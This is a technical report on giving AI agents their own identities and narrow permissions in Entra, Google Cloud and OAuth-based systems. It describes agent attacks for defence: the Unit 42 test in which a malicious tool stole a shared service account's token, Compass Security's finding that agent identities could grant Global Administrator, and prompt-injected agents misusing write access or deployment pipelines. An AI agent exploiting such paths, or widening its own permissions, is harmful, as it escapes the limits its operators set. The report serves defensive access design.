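Google's default gives the strongest protection against a copied token. Entra separates agents' permissions and log entries but lets them share a credential, so anyone who steals the blueprint's credential can act as every agent under it. If the invented firm put all three agents under one blueprint, the thief would get the same 8 pairs as with the old shared account. The systems differ much less in how they handle a hijacked agent.

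### Managed identity, certificate or stored secret

Entra customers have to choose which type of credential the blueprint authenticates with. Microsoft describes a client secret, a text string that works like a password, as the simplest to configure, but someone has to store it safely and replace it by hand. A certificate is stronger because its private key never has to leave the machine, although the firm still has to renew the certificate and protect the key.

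For production, Microsoft prefers a managed identity, which Azure, its cloud, attaches to the resource hosting the agent. Azure handles the identity's keys, and the blueprint lists the managed identity as trusted, so the firm has no secret to store. Microsoft's protocol guide and best-practice guide both advise against client secrets in production.

Foundry sets this up automatically. Its hosting service uses the project's managed identity to authenticate the blueprint, then exchanges tokens until it has one for the agent. Administrators sometimes grant the data permissions to the managed identity by mistake. The agent identity needs them instead, because in this chain the managed identity only authenticates the blueprint.

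Credential lifetimes also vary widely. Microsoft tells customers to replace certificates at least once a year, while Google's last a day. A thief who copies a certificate's private key could therefore use it for up to a year in the first case and up to 24 hours in the second. Microsoft also recommends keeping private keys in a key vault or dedicated hardware. It recommends separate blueprints or credentials for development, testing and production, so that a secret leaked from a test machine doesn't work on the live ledger.

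A managed identity removes the stored secret, but other code on the same host may still be able to request a token from the cloud platform, so it matters which programs share the host. A malicious tool inside the agent can also request one.

### Keeping outside keys away from the agent

An outside service, such as a helpdesk or payment service, may accept only its own API key, so an agent with its own identity would still need that key. Microsoft says it already sees agents abusing shared secrets such as API keys and expects abuse of bearer tokens to follow, but it gives no figures.

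A credential vault stores such keys centrally and releases them only to approved agents. The agent authenticates to the vault with its own identity, so the key doesn't have to be in its code or settings. AWS says its token vault releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that originally obtained it, and connects to Secrets Manager, its storage service for secrets, to protect API keys. Google's similar service, auth manager, records the agent's SPIFFE name whenever the agent uses a user's credentials.

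If an agent retrieves a key from a vault and sends it to a service, the key is briefly in the agent's memory, where a hijacked agent or malicious tool might copy it. A gateway between the agent and the service avoids this by adding the key after the request has left the agent. Google Cloud describes such an arrangement for users' credentials in Gemini Enterprise, its workplace AI product. The auth manager encrypts the credential and only the gateway decrypts it, so the agent never has the usable version. Google makes this claim for users' credentials that pass through its gateway, not for every key in the vault, so a buyer should ask which keys the agent can see.

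Even a gateway only prevents theft of the key. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the gateway still adds the key to the agent's requests, but the attacker can't copy the key and use it later.

### Default identities that agents share

A hosting platform may give an agent a shared identity unless someone asks for a separate one. In Foundry, all unpublished agents in a project use the same identity, which Microsoft says simplifies permissions during development. Publishing an agent gives it its own blueprint and identity. The shared identity's roles don't carry over, so the team has to assign roles again and can leave out the ones the agent doesn't need. Until it is published, an agent that people rely on for real work still uses a shared account, even though the directory lists its identity as an agent identity.

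In March 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that a shared default account could be a security risk. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test on Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google Cloud service for hosting agents. By default, an agent there ran under a Google-managed service account shared across the whole project. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested that account's credentials from Google's metadata service, which gives programs information about the machine they run on.

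With the stolen credentials, the researchers could read all the data in the project's Cloud Storage, including data that had nothing to do with the agent. They could also download private Google software images and list others they hadn't known about. The token's scopes, which customers couldn't edit, also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the account lacked the separate permissions needed to open anyone's mail or files.

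The researchers started with an agent they had made malicious themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show that an outsider could have taken over an ordinary one. An attacker would need to get harmful code deployed, perhaps by publishing a ready-made agent for others to copy, or find an agent with a tool that could send the same request. After that, the damage would depend on the default account's permissions, regardless of how many harmless agents the project had.

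Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also recommended that customers replace the default service account with their own, which they can limit to the permissions the agent needs. Google told Unit 42 that controls already prevented attackers from altering the images Google supplies to other customers. Google has since changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work.

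A custom service account removes the excess permissions, but it separates agents only if each agent has its own account. Agents don't share a Google Agent Identity by default, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. Token binding would also have made the stolen token useless outside the runtime, though the malicious tool could still have used it from inside.

Administrators can check which identity a Google-hosted agent uses by looking at the "effectiveIdentity" field in the agent's record. According to Google Cloud, this field contains the agent's own identity if it has one and the name of a service account if it doesn't. Every agent in the inventory is worth checking, because a developer who left out one setting would otherwise have no reason to notice the omission.

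### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Vendors disagree about whether agents need a new type of identity. Microsoft created one, whereas plain SPIFFE treats an agent like any other running program. SPIFFE follows workload identity, the established practice of giving each running program an identity based on where and how it runs.

Microsoft argues that an agent should be able to register as an agent rather than an ordinary client application, and hold its own privileges instead of relying only on a user's. In its planning guide, Microsoft says service principals suit programs with predictable behaviour. An agent identity, by contrast, has a sponsor, restrictions on some powerful permissions, and log entries that make agents easier to find.

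DataRobot, which sells a platform for agents, makes a more technical case in *What a first-class agent identity actually is* for giving each agent a stable identity above that of the program it runs in, as in Microsoft's and AWS's products. An agent may start and stop often, move between programs, or create sub-agents that have no program of their own for a system like SPIRE to check. When several agents run inside one program, the program's identity can't show which of them acted.

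That argument is strongest for sub-agents. If each agent runs in its own program, like the invented firm's invoice agent, a workload identity already gives it a separate name, permissions and log entries. TrueFoundry treats SPIFFE as a base layer that proves which program is running, while registration, permissions and delegation work as they would with any other credential. Google's agent identities are SPIFFE names with rules suited to agents, which also suggests that the existing approach can be extended.

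The new type also builds on existing ones. An Entra agent identity is technically a special kind of service principal, and Datadog notes that all the objects in Agent ID are subtypes of ones Entra already had. Some of the promised traceability is missing too. Microsoft acknowledges that Entra's audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from other types by default, and that the logs list operations started by an agent identity under "service principal", so an administrator has to look up the identifier to find out that it belongs to an agent.

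In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose to test how well existing standards work for agents, including SPIFFE for identifying them, OAuth for authorising them, and SCIM for creating and removing their accounts across systems. They also ask three questions on which vendors disagree: how AI agents differ from other software agents, whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

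The consultation closed on 2 April 2026. Fisher and Galluzzo's NIST post, which drew on the comments, supports giving agents separate identities, but addressing its criticisms of current practice doesn't require a new type of identity. The concept paper sets no requirements. NIST said that the comments would help it decide whether to build a demonstration with commercial products, and that it planned to produce a practice guide at the end. The project would initially cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

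A firm can give each agent its own identity now. If its directory offers an agent type, using that type makes agents easier to list and lets administrators apply rules to all of them at once. If it doesn't, a dedicated service principal or SPIFFE name for each agent still separates their permissions, but someone has to record each agent's sponsor and purpose by hand. The choice of type matters most where several agents share one program, because a workload identity would give them all the same account.

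## Limiting what each identity can reach

A separate identity narrows an agent's reach only if administrators give it less access than the shared account had. Microsoft says a new agent identity in Entra starts with limited permissions, such as those it inherits from its blueprint. But teams may add broad permissions when the agent's work expands, as they may with a shared account, and Microsoft says this is common.

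### Turning a task into permissions

The agent's inventory record already states its purpose. Whoever designs the permissions writes that purpose out as pairs of resource and operation, then makes each pair as narrow as the systems allow. Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams, and limiting them by resource, by data and by operation. For the invented firm's invoice agent, the result could look like this:

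| Pair | Which part of the resource | Which operations |
|---|---|---|
| mailbox-read | The invoices mailbox only | Read messages and attachments |
| ledger-read | Supplier accounts and open invoices, not payroll | Look up entries |
| ledger-write | The same supplier accounts | Enter a draft invoice, but not change bank details or release a payment |

The last row narrows the permission the firm rated most dangerous. With this limit, a hijacked agent can still enter a false invoice, but someone else has to release the money.

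Some systems offer only two permissions, "read everything" and "write everything". If the ledger is one of them, the firm can put a small program in front of it that holds the broad permission and accepts only requests to enter an invoice. The agent can call that program but has no permissions on the ledger itself. The program could become a confused deputy, so it has to check each request instead of assuming that the agent already did.

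When an agent needs both read and write access, granting them separately lets the firm attach conditions to the write permission and leave the read permission in place. Microsoft suggests using different roles or tools for gathering evidence and for acting on it, with an extra approval before deletions, exports or privilege changes. Read permissions need limits too, because an agent that can read every customer's record and reply to strangers can leak the records without changing anything.

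In most systems grants add together, so a narrow grant doesn't cancel a broad one. An application permission to read mail covers every mailbox in the tenant. Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, has its own roles that can limit an agent to chosen mailboxes, but an agent granted both can still read every mailbox. Compass Security notes that agents can also get access through Exchange, Teams and third-party applications, so a reviewer has to check those as well as the directory's own roles.

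Inherited permissions are also easy to miss because, as Compass found, they don't appear on the agent identity's own record. An agent inherits a permission if its blueprint allows this and an administrator has consented to the permission on the blueprint principal. Administrators can list the inheritable permissions one by one or allow all of them for a given system. If they allow all of them, agents also inherit any permissions for that system that the blueprint receives later. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list.

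### Choosing the right kind of grant

| Tool | What it controls | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Role on one resource | One vault, database or storage area | By default, for data and cloud resources |
| Directory role | Management of users, groups, devices or a Microsoft service | Only if the agent's job is administration |
| Group | Whatever the group can use | When several identities need the same access for the same reason |
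| Access package | A bundle of grants, with approval and expiry | When access should end unless someone renews it |
| Deny rule | Named operations, whatever other grants allow | To rule out the most harmful operations |
| Principal access boundary | The set of resources an identity can use | To contain mistaken grants elsewhere |
| Conditional Access | Whether Entra issues a token for a system | To keep whole classes of agent away from a system |

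Microsoft recommends that an agent needing an Azure key vault get a reader role on that vault alone. The level at which a role is granted matters as much as the role itself, because a role on a whole Azure subscription or Google Cloud project usually covers everything inside it, including resources added later.

Directory roles give administrative power, so few agents should have one. Microsoft advises using them only if a suitable low-privilege role exists. Some of these roles can be restricted to an administrative unit, which is a named subset of a directory's users, groups and devices. For example, an agent that assigns software licences to support staff could hold the licence role for a unit containing only those staff. An administrative unit doesn't limit access to data in the ledger or any other application.

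Assigning access through groups saves work but makes changes harder to notice. If an administrator gives a group access to a new system, every agent in the group gets that access without any change to its own record. Groups whose members are selected by rules can also become outdated. Entradiff's *Conditional Access*, a log of changes to Microsoft's products and documentation, records that Microsoft set 3 November 2026 as the deadline for replacing rules that use the "MemberOf" operator, because memberships that depend on it stop updating.

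According to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, direct grants last indefinitely and bypass approval. The alternative is an access package, which can contain group memberships, directory roles and API permissions, although Microsoft lists API permissions for agents as a preview feature. The agent, its owner or its sponsor can request the package, and access begins once an approver accepts. As the end date approaches, the sponsor receives a notice and can request an extension, which may require new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. Microsoft suggests packages for fleets of agents with the same needs, such as customer support agents.

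Microsoft recommends that an identity administrator check an agent's sponsor, permissions, groups, administrative units and applicable access rules before the agent moves to production. The administrator can also compare the agent's grants with the list of pairs and remove any grants that nobody can explain.

### Setting an outer limit

Each permission grant adds access, and an administrator may later grant an agent too much. An outer limit blocks access beyond it, even if a later grant allows that access. Google Cloud offers a principal access boundary, which limits the resources an agent can use regardless of its other permissions, and deny policies, which forbid particular operations even if another policy allows them.

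Suppose the invented firm keeps its ledger and customer records in separate Google Cloud projects and uses a boundary to confine the invoice agent to the ledger project. If someone later grants the agent read access to customer records by mistake, the grant has no effect. The boundary wouldn't restrict a grant of full control over the ledger, though, because the ledger is inside it. To stop the agent from deleting records or changing who has access, the firm would need a deny rule.

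Google also has service perimeters, which surround a group of services instead of limiting one principal. An administrator can write rules that let a named agent identity cross a perimeter. Perimeters suit data that almost no agent should take outside a project.

Whichever tool a firm uses, the people who grant everyday permissions should not also be able to change the outer limit. Otherwise someone in a hurry can lift the limit and add a permission it would have blocked.

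### Conditional Access and custom attributes

The nearest general equivalent in Entra is Conditional Access, a set of rules that Entra applies before it issues a token. An agent using its own identity can't supply a second factor as a person can, so the only available control is to block access, as Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains. Each rule also applies to a whole system, so a rule can keep the support agent out of the ledger but can't give the invoice agent read-only access to it.

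Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent unless a rule blocks unapproved agents. The agent still needs permission on the target system before the token is much use, but without such a rule, no second check stops an agent that has too much access.

Selecting agents individually becomes impractical as their number grows. A firm can instead label its agents and systems with custom security attributes, which have fixed names and values. Microsoft gives the example of an Environment attribute used to keep non-production agents out of production. According to Microsoft's *Create Custom Security Attributes for Agent and Resource Classification*, the labels for agents and target systems need to be designed together, which requires agreement from each system's owner.

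The obvious rule is to block agents labelled "Test" from systems labelled "Production". It fails if someone forgets a label, because an unlabelled agent isn't a test agent and an unlabelled system isn't a production system. The firm can avoid this by reversing both conditions:

1. Apply the rule to all agent identities except those labelled "Production".
2. Apply it to all systems except those labelled "Test".
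3. Set the control to "Block".
4. Run the rule in report-only mode, in which Entra logs what it would have blocked but lets requests through.
5. Correct any missing labels, then turn the rule on.

An unlabelled agent can then get tokens only for test systems, and only production agents can get tokens for an unlabelled system. The procedure is adapted from Microsoft's published procedure for blocking all agents except approved ones. The labels are themselves security settings, because anyone who can relabel a test agent can give it access to production. Microsoft's list of roles that agents may hold includes roles for reading these labels but not the one for assigning them.

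Labels can also limit which agents call each other. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, a set of notes from a proof of concept, describes two budget agents with a Finance label and a staff-menu agent with none. Only agents with matching labels could call each other. The project simulated this rule in a program running beside each agent, so it illustrates the design but does not test how Entra enforces it.

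Several kinds of access fall outside a rule written for agent identities:

- If an agent acts for a signed-in user, the rules for that user apply. Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records a clarification from Microsoft that selecting an agent identity doesn't cover such requests.
- An agent's paired user account needs a rule of its own.
- An API key that works without Entra bypasses Conditional Access entirely.
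- Conditional Access doesn't apply in a tenant that uses security defaults, Entra's simpler built-in protections.

Entra also evaluates the rules only when an agent requests a token, usually when the previous one expires, so a new block may take time to affect an agent that already has a token. The feature requires a paid licence, which Entradiff lists as either Microsoft 365 E7, or Agent 365 together with at least Entra P1 or Microsoft 365 E3.

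### Temporary elevation

Microsoft recommends giving an agent a minimal baseline role, granting it a higher permission for one workflow, and automatically returning it to the baseline when that workflow ends. This makes the added privileges temporary without changing the agent's identity.

Suppose the invoice agent has mailbox-read and ledger-read all week, but ledger-write only for a one-hour payment run. On the firm's invented weights, its identity exposes 12 points of harm during that hour and 2 during the other 167. The weekly average is about 2.1 points, compared with 12 if ledger-write were permanent.

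That average describes the risk from a thief who uses a stolen credential at a random moment, or from an agent that oversteps between runs. It understates the risk of hijacking if the agent reads invoices during the payment run, because the agent then has ledger-write when it reads the planted text. The firm can reduce this risk by having the agent read the mail beforehand and save only the supplier number, amount and date, which an ordinary program then enters during the run. This would keep a planted instruction to change bank details out of the run, though a false amount could still get through.

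A schedule or a person should start any temporary increase in an agent's permissions, because if the agent could start one itself, a hijacked agent could too. The grant should also have an expiry time, since a script that removes the permission as its last step won't do so if it crashes halfway. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

Microsoft's *Create an access package in entitlement management* distinguishes active role assignments from eligible ones, which someone has to activate before use. A time-limited active assignment is simpler for an unattended agent. With either type, access can outlast the assignment if an application, such as a ledger, reads permissions from the token instead of looking them up. A token issued just before the assignment ends works until it expires, so with one-hour tokens, a one-hour assignment can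 give nearly two hours of access.

### What Microsoft blocks, and what Compass could assign

Microsoft blocks agents from having certain roles and permissions, no matter who approves them. It says an agent can't be a Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator. Agents also can't have some permissions in Microsoft Graph, the API for Entra and Microsoft 365, including those to manage all applications or all user accounts.

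Microsoft describes the remaining roles as lower-privileged, but the more than 80 roles on its list include the administrators of Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. An Exchange Administrator can give an account access to other people's mailboxes. The list also includes AI Administrator, which Compass found could add credentials to blueprints. Microsoft changes these restrictions over time. It once stated in its documentation that agents couldn't have custom roles, which let an administrator choose individual permissions, but Entradiff records that agents can now have them.

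In research published in June 2026, Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions on 79 systems to an agent identity. Entra blocked 97 of them, about 9 per cent, and allowed 944. Compass classed six of the allowed permissions, all in Microsoft Graph, as dangerous:

| Allowed permission | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Application.ReadUpdate.All | Existing applications, including the credentials they sign in with |
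| RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory | Who holds directory roles |
| RoleEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.Directory | Who may activate directory roles |
| PrivilegedAccess.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup | Access to groups under privileged management |
| PrivilegedAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup | Who belongs to those groups |
| PrivilegedEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.AzureADGroup | Who may activate membership of them |

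Some of these permissions let an agent get around the blocks. Entra blocks agents from getting Application.ReadWrite.All, but an agent with Application.ReadUpdate.All can still add a credential to an existing application. Anyone who has that credential can then sign in as the application. Compass also used an agent identity with RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory to make a user account a Global Administrator, the most powerful role, which agents can't hold themselves. For Azure resources, Compass saw no restrictions and could make an agent identity an Owner, which has full control.

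The test shows that administrators still need to review each agent's access, even with Microsoft's list. Many of the 944 permissions are harmless, and Compass singled out only six in Graph, though it also mentioned one in Entra's synchronisation service as notable. The test doesn't show that agents commonly have these permissions, which an administrator has to grant. Compass spent about two weeks on the research, didn't consider Conditional Access, and warned that the product was changing quickly. An administrator can repeat the useful part of the test in an afternoon by searching the tenant for agents with any of the six permissions or the Owner role on an Azure subscription.

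### Counting indirect reach

In Compass's Global Administrator example, an identity's total reach exceeds its direct reach. The same can happen with much more ordinary permissions. Microsoft warns that roles which each look reasonable can combine to allow a chain of harmful actions, and recommends analysing them together.

The invented firm's coding agent has repository-read and repository-write, so its direct reach is 2 pairs. Suppose any change to the repository starts a deployment pipeline, a program that installs new code on live systems. The pipeline has its own identity, with ledger-write and customer-write, so it can update both databases. A hijacked coding agent could write code that alters bank details or customer records, and the pipeline would run it, so the agent's total reach is 4 pairs.

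Under the firm's weights, those 4 pairs give the coding agent 13 points, compared with 12 for the invoice agent. That makes the coding agent the most dangerous of the three, although it had looked like the safest. It can even reach customer-write, which the old shared account never had directly.

A reviewer can find such chains by asking two questions about each pair an agent has. If the agent can read the resource, does the resource contain a working credential? If the agent can write to it, which programs act on the change, and with whose permissions? The reviewer adds any new pairs to the list and asks the same questions about them, until no new pairs turn up.

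The fix is to separate proposing a change from releasing it. The coding agent may write only to its own branch, a separate working copy of the code, and the pipeline deploys only from the main branch. A person has to approve each change before it joins the main branch. The repository must prevent the agent from approving its own changes or editing the pipeline's instructions.

Many pipelines run tests on every branch. If the test stage can read the production credential, code on the agent's branch can use it before anyone has reviewed the change. The firm should therefore release that credential only to the deployment stage, after approval.

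| Agent | Direct reach | Total reach before repair | Total reach after repair | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Support agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

The repair lowers the mean exposure from about 9.3 points to 5.7. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the reviewer as a complete barrier. A reviewer who approves long changes without reading them restores the agent's access to the 4 pairs. The firm can limit that risk by reducing the pipeline's permissions. If the pipeline needs customer-write only for rare database changes, the firm can grant it temporarily, just as the invoice agent gets temporary access for its payment run.

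Microsoft recommends keeping agents' configurations in source control so that colleagues can review changes. But if a pipeline automatically applies permission settings from the repository, an agent with write access to it could change its own permissions. The settings should be in a repository that the agent can't write to.

### Permissions in advance or at each request

This procedure assumes that someone can list the permissions an agent will need before it starts work. That is reasonable for an agent that processes invoices but harder for an assistant that receives a different task every hour. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent decides to do it.

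In their example, a user asks an agent to prepare a report from approved records. The agent could produce it by processing the records locally or by retrieving a larger dataset and sending it to an outside analysis service. A system that works out permissions from the second plan may classify them all as necessary, even though the agent could complete the task without them. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for an adequate plan π whose required permissions A(π) fit within the current grant G (A(π) ⊆ G), and to request more permissions only if it finds none.

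In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei object to fixed tokens and scopes because a token can't adapt to new circumstances once the directory has issued it, and an agent may come up with an action that nobody listed. They propose checking each request against the agent's identity, the delegation it acts under and the resources that delegation covers. A delegation could expire after ten seconds or apply only on secure hardware. They limit resources more than operations because they consider it infeasible to list every operation. For example, an agent could be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets.

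An approval can also become outdated before the approved action takes place. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of the agent's limits and then waits in a queue. Market conditions worsen, the system lowers the limits in version 42, and a gateway refuses the old order before it reaches the broker. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker and claims evidence only for that setting.

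Other systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey check the arguments of each tool call, derive rules from trusted parts of the task, or track where data came from. All of them need accurate rules and a checkpoint that the agent can't bypass. Restrictions can also be lost between components. For example, a user may allow an agent to send one summary to Alice, while the agent's credential permits it to send any mail. The mail service will then accept a message to Bob, because the credential is valid and the service has no record of the user's restriction.

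A limit that several agents share needs a central record. If an agent that may buy one item gives two other agents permission to buy one each, they can buy two between them without either exceeding its own limit. A central record that reserves the purchase for one agent prevents this, but the firm must then run another service and keep it available.

Requests for human approval may add the most work. Suppose the support agent handles 400 tickets a day and makes three tool calls for each, which means 1,200 checks. If 5 per cent of them need a person, that person spends an hour a day approving 60 similar requests at a minute each, and may soon stop reading them. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, grouping related operations into one request, and authorising limited exploration before the agent proposes a plan.

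Automating the decision makes planted text a problem again. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent make a permitted choice from information that expands its authority. A trusted directory can supply Alice's address, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't authorise the agent to do so. If a language model judges whether each request fits the task, the firm has to make sure that such instructions can't influence the model's judgement.

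All of these proposals keep limits set in advance. Shajari's agent can never exceed a declared ceiling, Ibrahim and Li add their checks to an organisation's existing rules, and Zhou and Zhang's planner starts from an existing grant. The invoice agent needs only narrow permanent permissions and a temporary write permission, and checking every request would add overhead for little gain. An assistant with unpredictable tasks needs a wider outer limit, and per-request checks are easier to justify there for the few actions that could do serious harm, such as paying money, deleting records or sending data outside the firm.

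## Letting an agent act for a user or pass work to another agent

An agent that works for people can use its own permissions or theirs, and this choice determines what it can access on each request. When there is a user, the choice depends on whether the answer should vary with who asks. An agent that answers questions about pay needs to use the user's permissions, while one that tells staff the office's opening hours can use its own.

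Some agents alternate between acting for a user and acting with their own permissions, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. The invented firm's support agent, for example, answers new tickets unattended with its own permissions. Suppose clerks can also ask it about customers. If the customer database refuses a clerk's request, the agent's program must not retry it with the agent's own permissions, because that would let the clerk get around the refusal. The firm can prevent this by creating a separate agent identity for each kind of work, so that the one serving clerks has no application permissions to fall back on.

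South points out that a long-running task may continue after its first access token expires, so the program needs a way to renew the token. Each renewal lets the agent keep using the clerk's rights after the clerk has gone home. For regular overnight work, a narrow application permission is usually clearer because the log then shows that the agent acted alone.

### What delegated access allows

Under delegated access, an agent's effective permissions are the intersection A ∩ U, where A is the set of resource-and-operation pairs that an administrator has granted the agent and U is the set that the user can use.

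Suppose the firm has 12,000 customers, 3,000 in each of four regions, and a clerk in the North may see only that region's customers. When the support agent acts for this clerk, the rule works out as follows:

| Pair | Granted to the agent | The clerk's own rights | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| customer-read | All 12,000 customers | 3,000 Northern customers | 3,000 Northern customers |
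| tickets-read | All tickets | Northern tickets | Northern tickets |
| tickets-write | Reply to any ticket | Reply to or delete Northern tickets | Reply to Northern tickets |
| mailbox-write | None | The clerk's own mailbox | None |

The agent can't show the clerk another region's customers, and it can't use the clerk's rights to delete tickets or send mail. With an application permission, it would search all 12,000 records to answer the same question from the clerk.

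The token normally identifies the clerk and has a scope such as customer-read, but it doesn't list the clerk's customers, so the customer database must look up the clerk's region itself. If the database checks only the scope, the clerk gets every record even though the directory issued the correct token. A tester can find this fault by signing in as a Northern clerk and asking the agent for a test customer in the South.

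The intersection protects much less when the user has broad rights. The head of customer support can read every customer's record and reply to any ticket, so U contains all of A, and A ∩ U equals A. If the head asks the agent to summarise a ticket that contains planted instructions, the hijacked agent can read 12,000 records, four times as many as it could for the clerk. For a senior user, the agent's own grant is the only real limit, yet administrators sometimes grant broad delegated permissions because they assume each user's rights will contain the agent.

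Limiting access to the current task narrows what the agent can do, whichever user it acts for. When the head opens a ticket, the helpdesk program could request a token that covers only that ticket's customer. If T is the set of pairs the task needs, the effective permissions become A ∩ U ∩ T, and the agent can read one record instead of 12,000. The program has to set this limit before the language model reads the ticket, because otherwise the planted text could influence the limit. The database also has to support limits this narrow, and many applications offer only broad scopes.

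If an agent serves four clerks at once, one from each region, and its program stores a live token for each, someone who takes over the program can reach all 12,000 customers, even though no single clerk can. The program should therefore keep each user's token out of the other users' sessions.

The other problem arises in group chats. If the head asks a question in a channel that the Northern clerk can read, the agent might use the head's rights and show the clerk the answer. South says that no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions. A firm could limit the agent to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see, but one junior member would then restrict the answers for the whole group.

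### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can act for a user through impersonation or delegation, which can give it the same access but leave different records. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes the two. It belongs to the OAuth family of standards, which covers how programs obtain and use access tokens. With impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so the system that receives it can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies both, and the agent keeps its own identity while it uses some of the user's rights.

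The token below, adapted from the standard's sample, uses delegation. Real tokens have longer identifiers and record times as numbers.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The firm's directory | Who issued and signed the token |
| sub | clerk-17 | The user whose rights apply |
| act | sub: support-agent | The agent now acting for that user |
| aud | customer-database | The system that should accept the token |
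| scope | customer-read | What the token allows there |
| exp | 10:15 | When the token expires |

Without the "act" (actor) field, this would be an impersonation token. The database would record that clerk-17 read a customer's file, and an investigator couldn't tell whether the clerk or the agent read it. The field helps only if the database copies it into its own log, which is worth checking with a test request.

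Impersonation doesn't necessarily give an agent more access than delegation. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can have a narrow scope, a short life or a single permitted use. A narrow impersonation token may therefore do less harm in the wrong hands than a broad delegation token, but it leaves a poorer record of who acted. South recommends replacing impersonation with delegation because agents that look like their users create gaps in accountability.

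To request delegation, a program sends the directory one token for the user and another for the agent. Under the standard, a request with only the user's token can't produce delegation. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee delegation, because the directory decides whether to identify the agent in the new token. A reviewer should therefore look at an issued token, not just at the request or the product's description.

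The directory also needs to check that this agent may act for this user. The standard's optional "may_act" field identifies who may act for the user. The standard also warns that if the directory accepts exchange requests without authenticating the program that sends them, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

South says that agents that operate a browser or desktop bypass authorisation designed for APIs. Such an agent clicks through pages in a session the user has already opened, so the application attributes its actions to the user. The agent's own grant A no longer limits it, and it can do whatever the user can do on those pages.

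### Agents that run on their builder's credentials

When an agent connects to a database under its builder's account, the intersection uses the builder's rights instead of each user's. If B is the set of pairs the builder can use, every user gets A ∩ B.

Suppose the head of customer support builds an agent this way and shares it with the Northern clerk. The clerk should see only 3,000 customers but can now ask about all 12,000. The agent is a confused deputy that uses the head's authority for anyone who can open it. The clerk can get this access without attacking anything or knowing that the database is applying the wrong rights.

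The agent's access also depends on the builder's job. If a promotion gives the builder wider access rights, every user of the agent may gain them too. If the builder leaves and the firm disables the account, the agent stops working, which tempts colleagues to keep the account open.

The usual fix is to have each user connect with their own account. If everyone should get the same answers, the firm can instead give the agent its own identity with narrow application permissions. Either option is better than using the builder's account, even when all current users have the builder's rights, because someone who later receives a link to the agent may not have those rights.

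### Reaching another company's application

Delegation becomes harder when the data is in an application that another company runs. Suppose the clerk wants the support agent to check a parcel in a delivery company's tracking application. Ordinarily, the delivery company shows the clerk a consent page and then issues a token to the agent. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that this connection is invisible to the directory, even when employees sign in to both programs through the directory.

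They propose that the directory approve the connection, in an arrangement called Cross App Access. At its centre is the ID-JAG, a short-lived signed statement from the directory that the agent trades for the application's own access token. The tracking application must already accept sign-ins from the firm's directory. The agent needs a registration with both the directory and the delivery company, and an administrator must have allowed it to act for users there with particular scopes. The process then has six steps:

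1. **Sign-in.** The clerk signs in to the agent through the firm's directory. The agent receives an identity assertion, a signed statement of who signed in.
2. **Request to the directory.** The agent authenticates itself and sends the assertion back to the directory. It names the delivery company's authorisation server (the service that issues tokens for the tracking application) and the scopes it wants.
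3. **Policy check.** The directory checks that it issued the assertion to this agent. It then applies the administrator's rules for this agent, user and application. It can refuse, allow fewer scopes or require the clerk to sign in again with stronger authentication.
4. **ID-JAG.** If the rules allow the request, the directory signs an ID-JAG that identifies the clerk, the agent's registration with the delivery company, the authorisation server and the allowed scopes.
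5. **Exchange.** The agent authenticates to the delivery company's authorisation server and presents the ID-JAG. The server checks the signature, confirms that the ID-JAG is meant for that server and that agent, and finds the clerk's local account. It applies its own rules, which may narrow the scopes again, and issues an access token.
6. **Call.** The agent uses that token to look up the parcel. The tracking application checks the token without contacting the firm's directory.

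The request can also describe limits in more detail than a scope does, for example by naming particular actions or types of data. This could enforce the narrow limit for each task if both the directory and the application support it.

A stolen ID-JAG is of little use alone, because the thief would also need the agent's credential at the delivery company. The directory can also bind the ID-JAG to a private key. According to Parecki and colleagues, the directory's response doesn't show whether it did so, so the agent's program has to inspect the ID-JAG to find out.

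Parecki and colleagues recommend this process only for programs that can keep a credential secret, and the ordinary consent page for the rest. A program on an employee's laptop often can't do this because the employee controls the machine, so a buyer should ask how a desktop agent authenticates in steps 2 and 5. They also forbid a directory from accepting its own ID-JAG and issuing an access token within the same domain, because this could unintentionally widen access. For internal systems, such as its own ledger, the firm can use ordinary token exchange instead.

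### What the directory gains and what it misses

With Cross App Access, the directory can record which agent asked to act for which user, in which application and with which scopes. An administrator can block an agent from an application for everyone, or remove one user's access by changing their group membership, without asking the delivery company to find and cancel individual consents.

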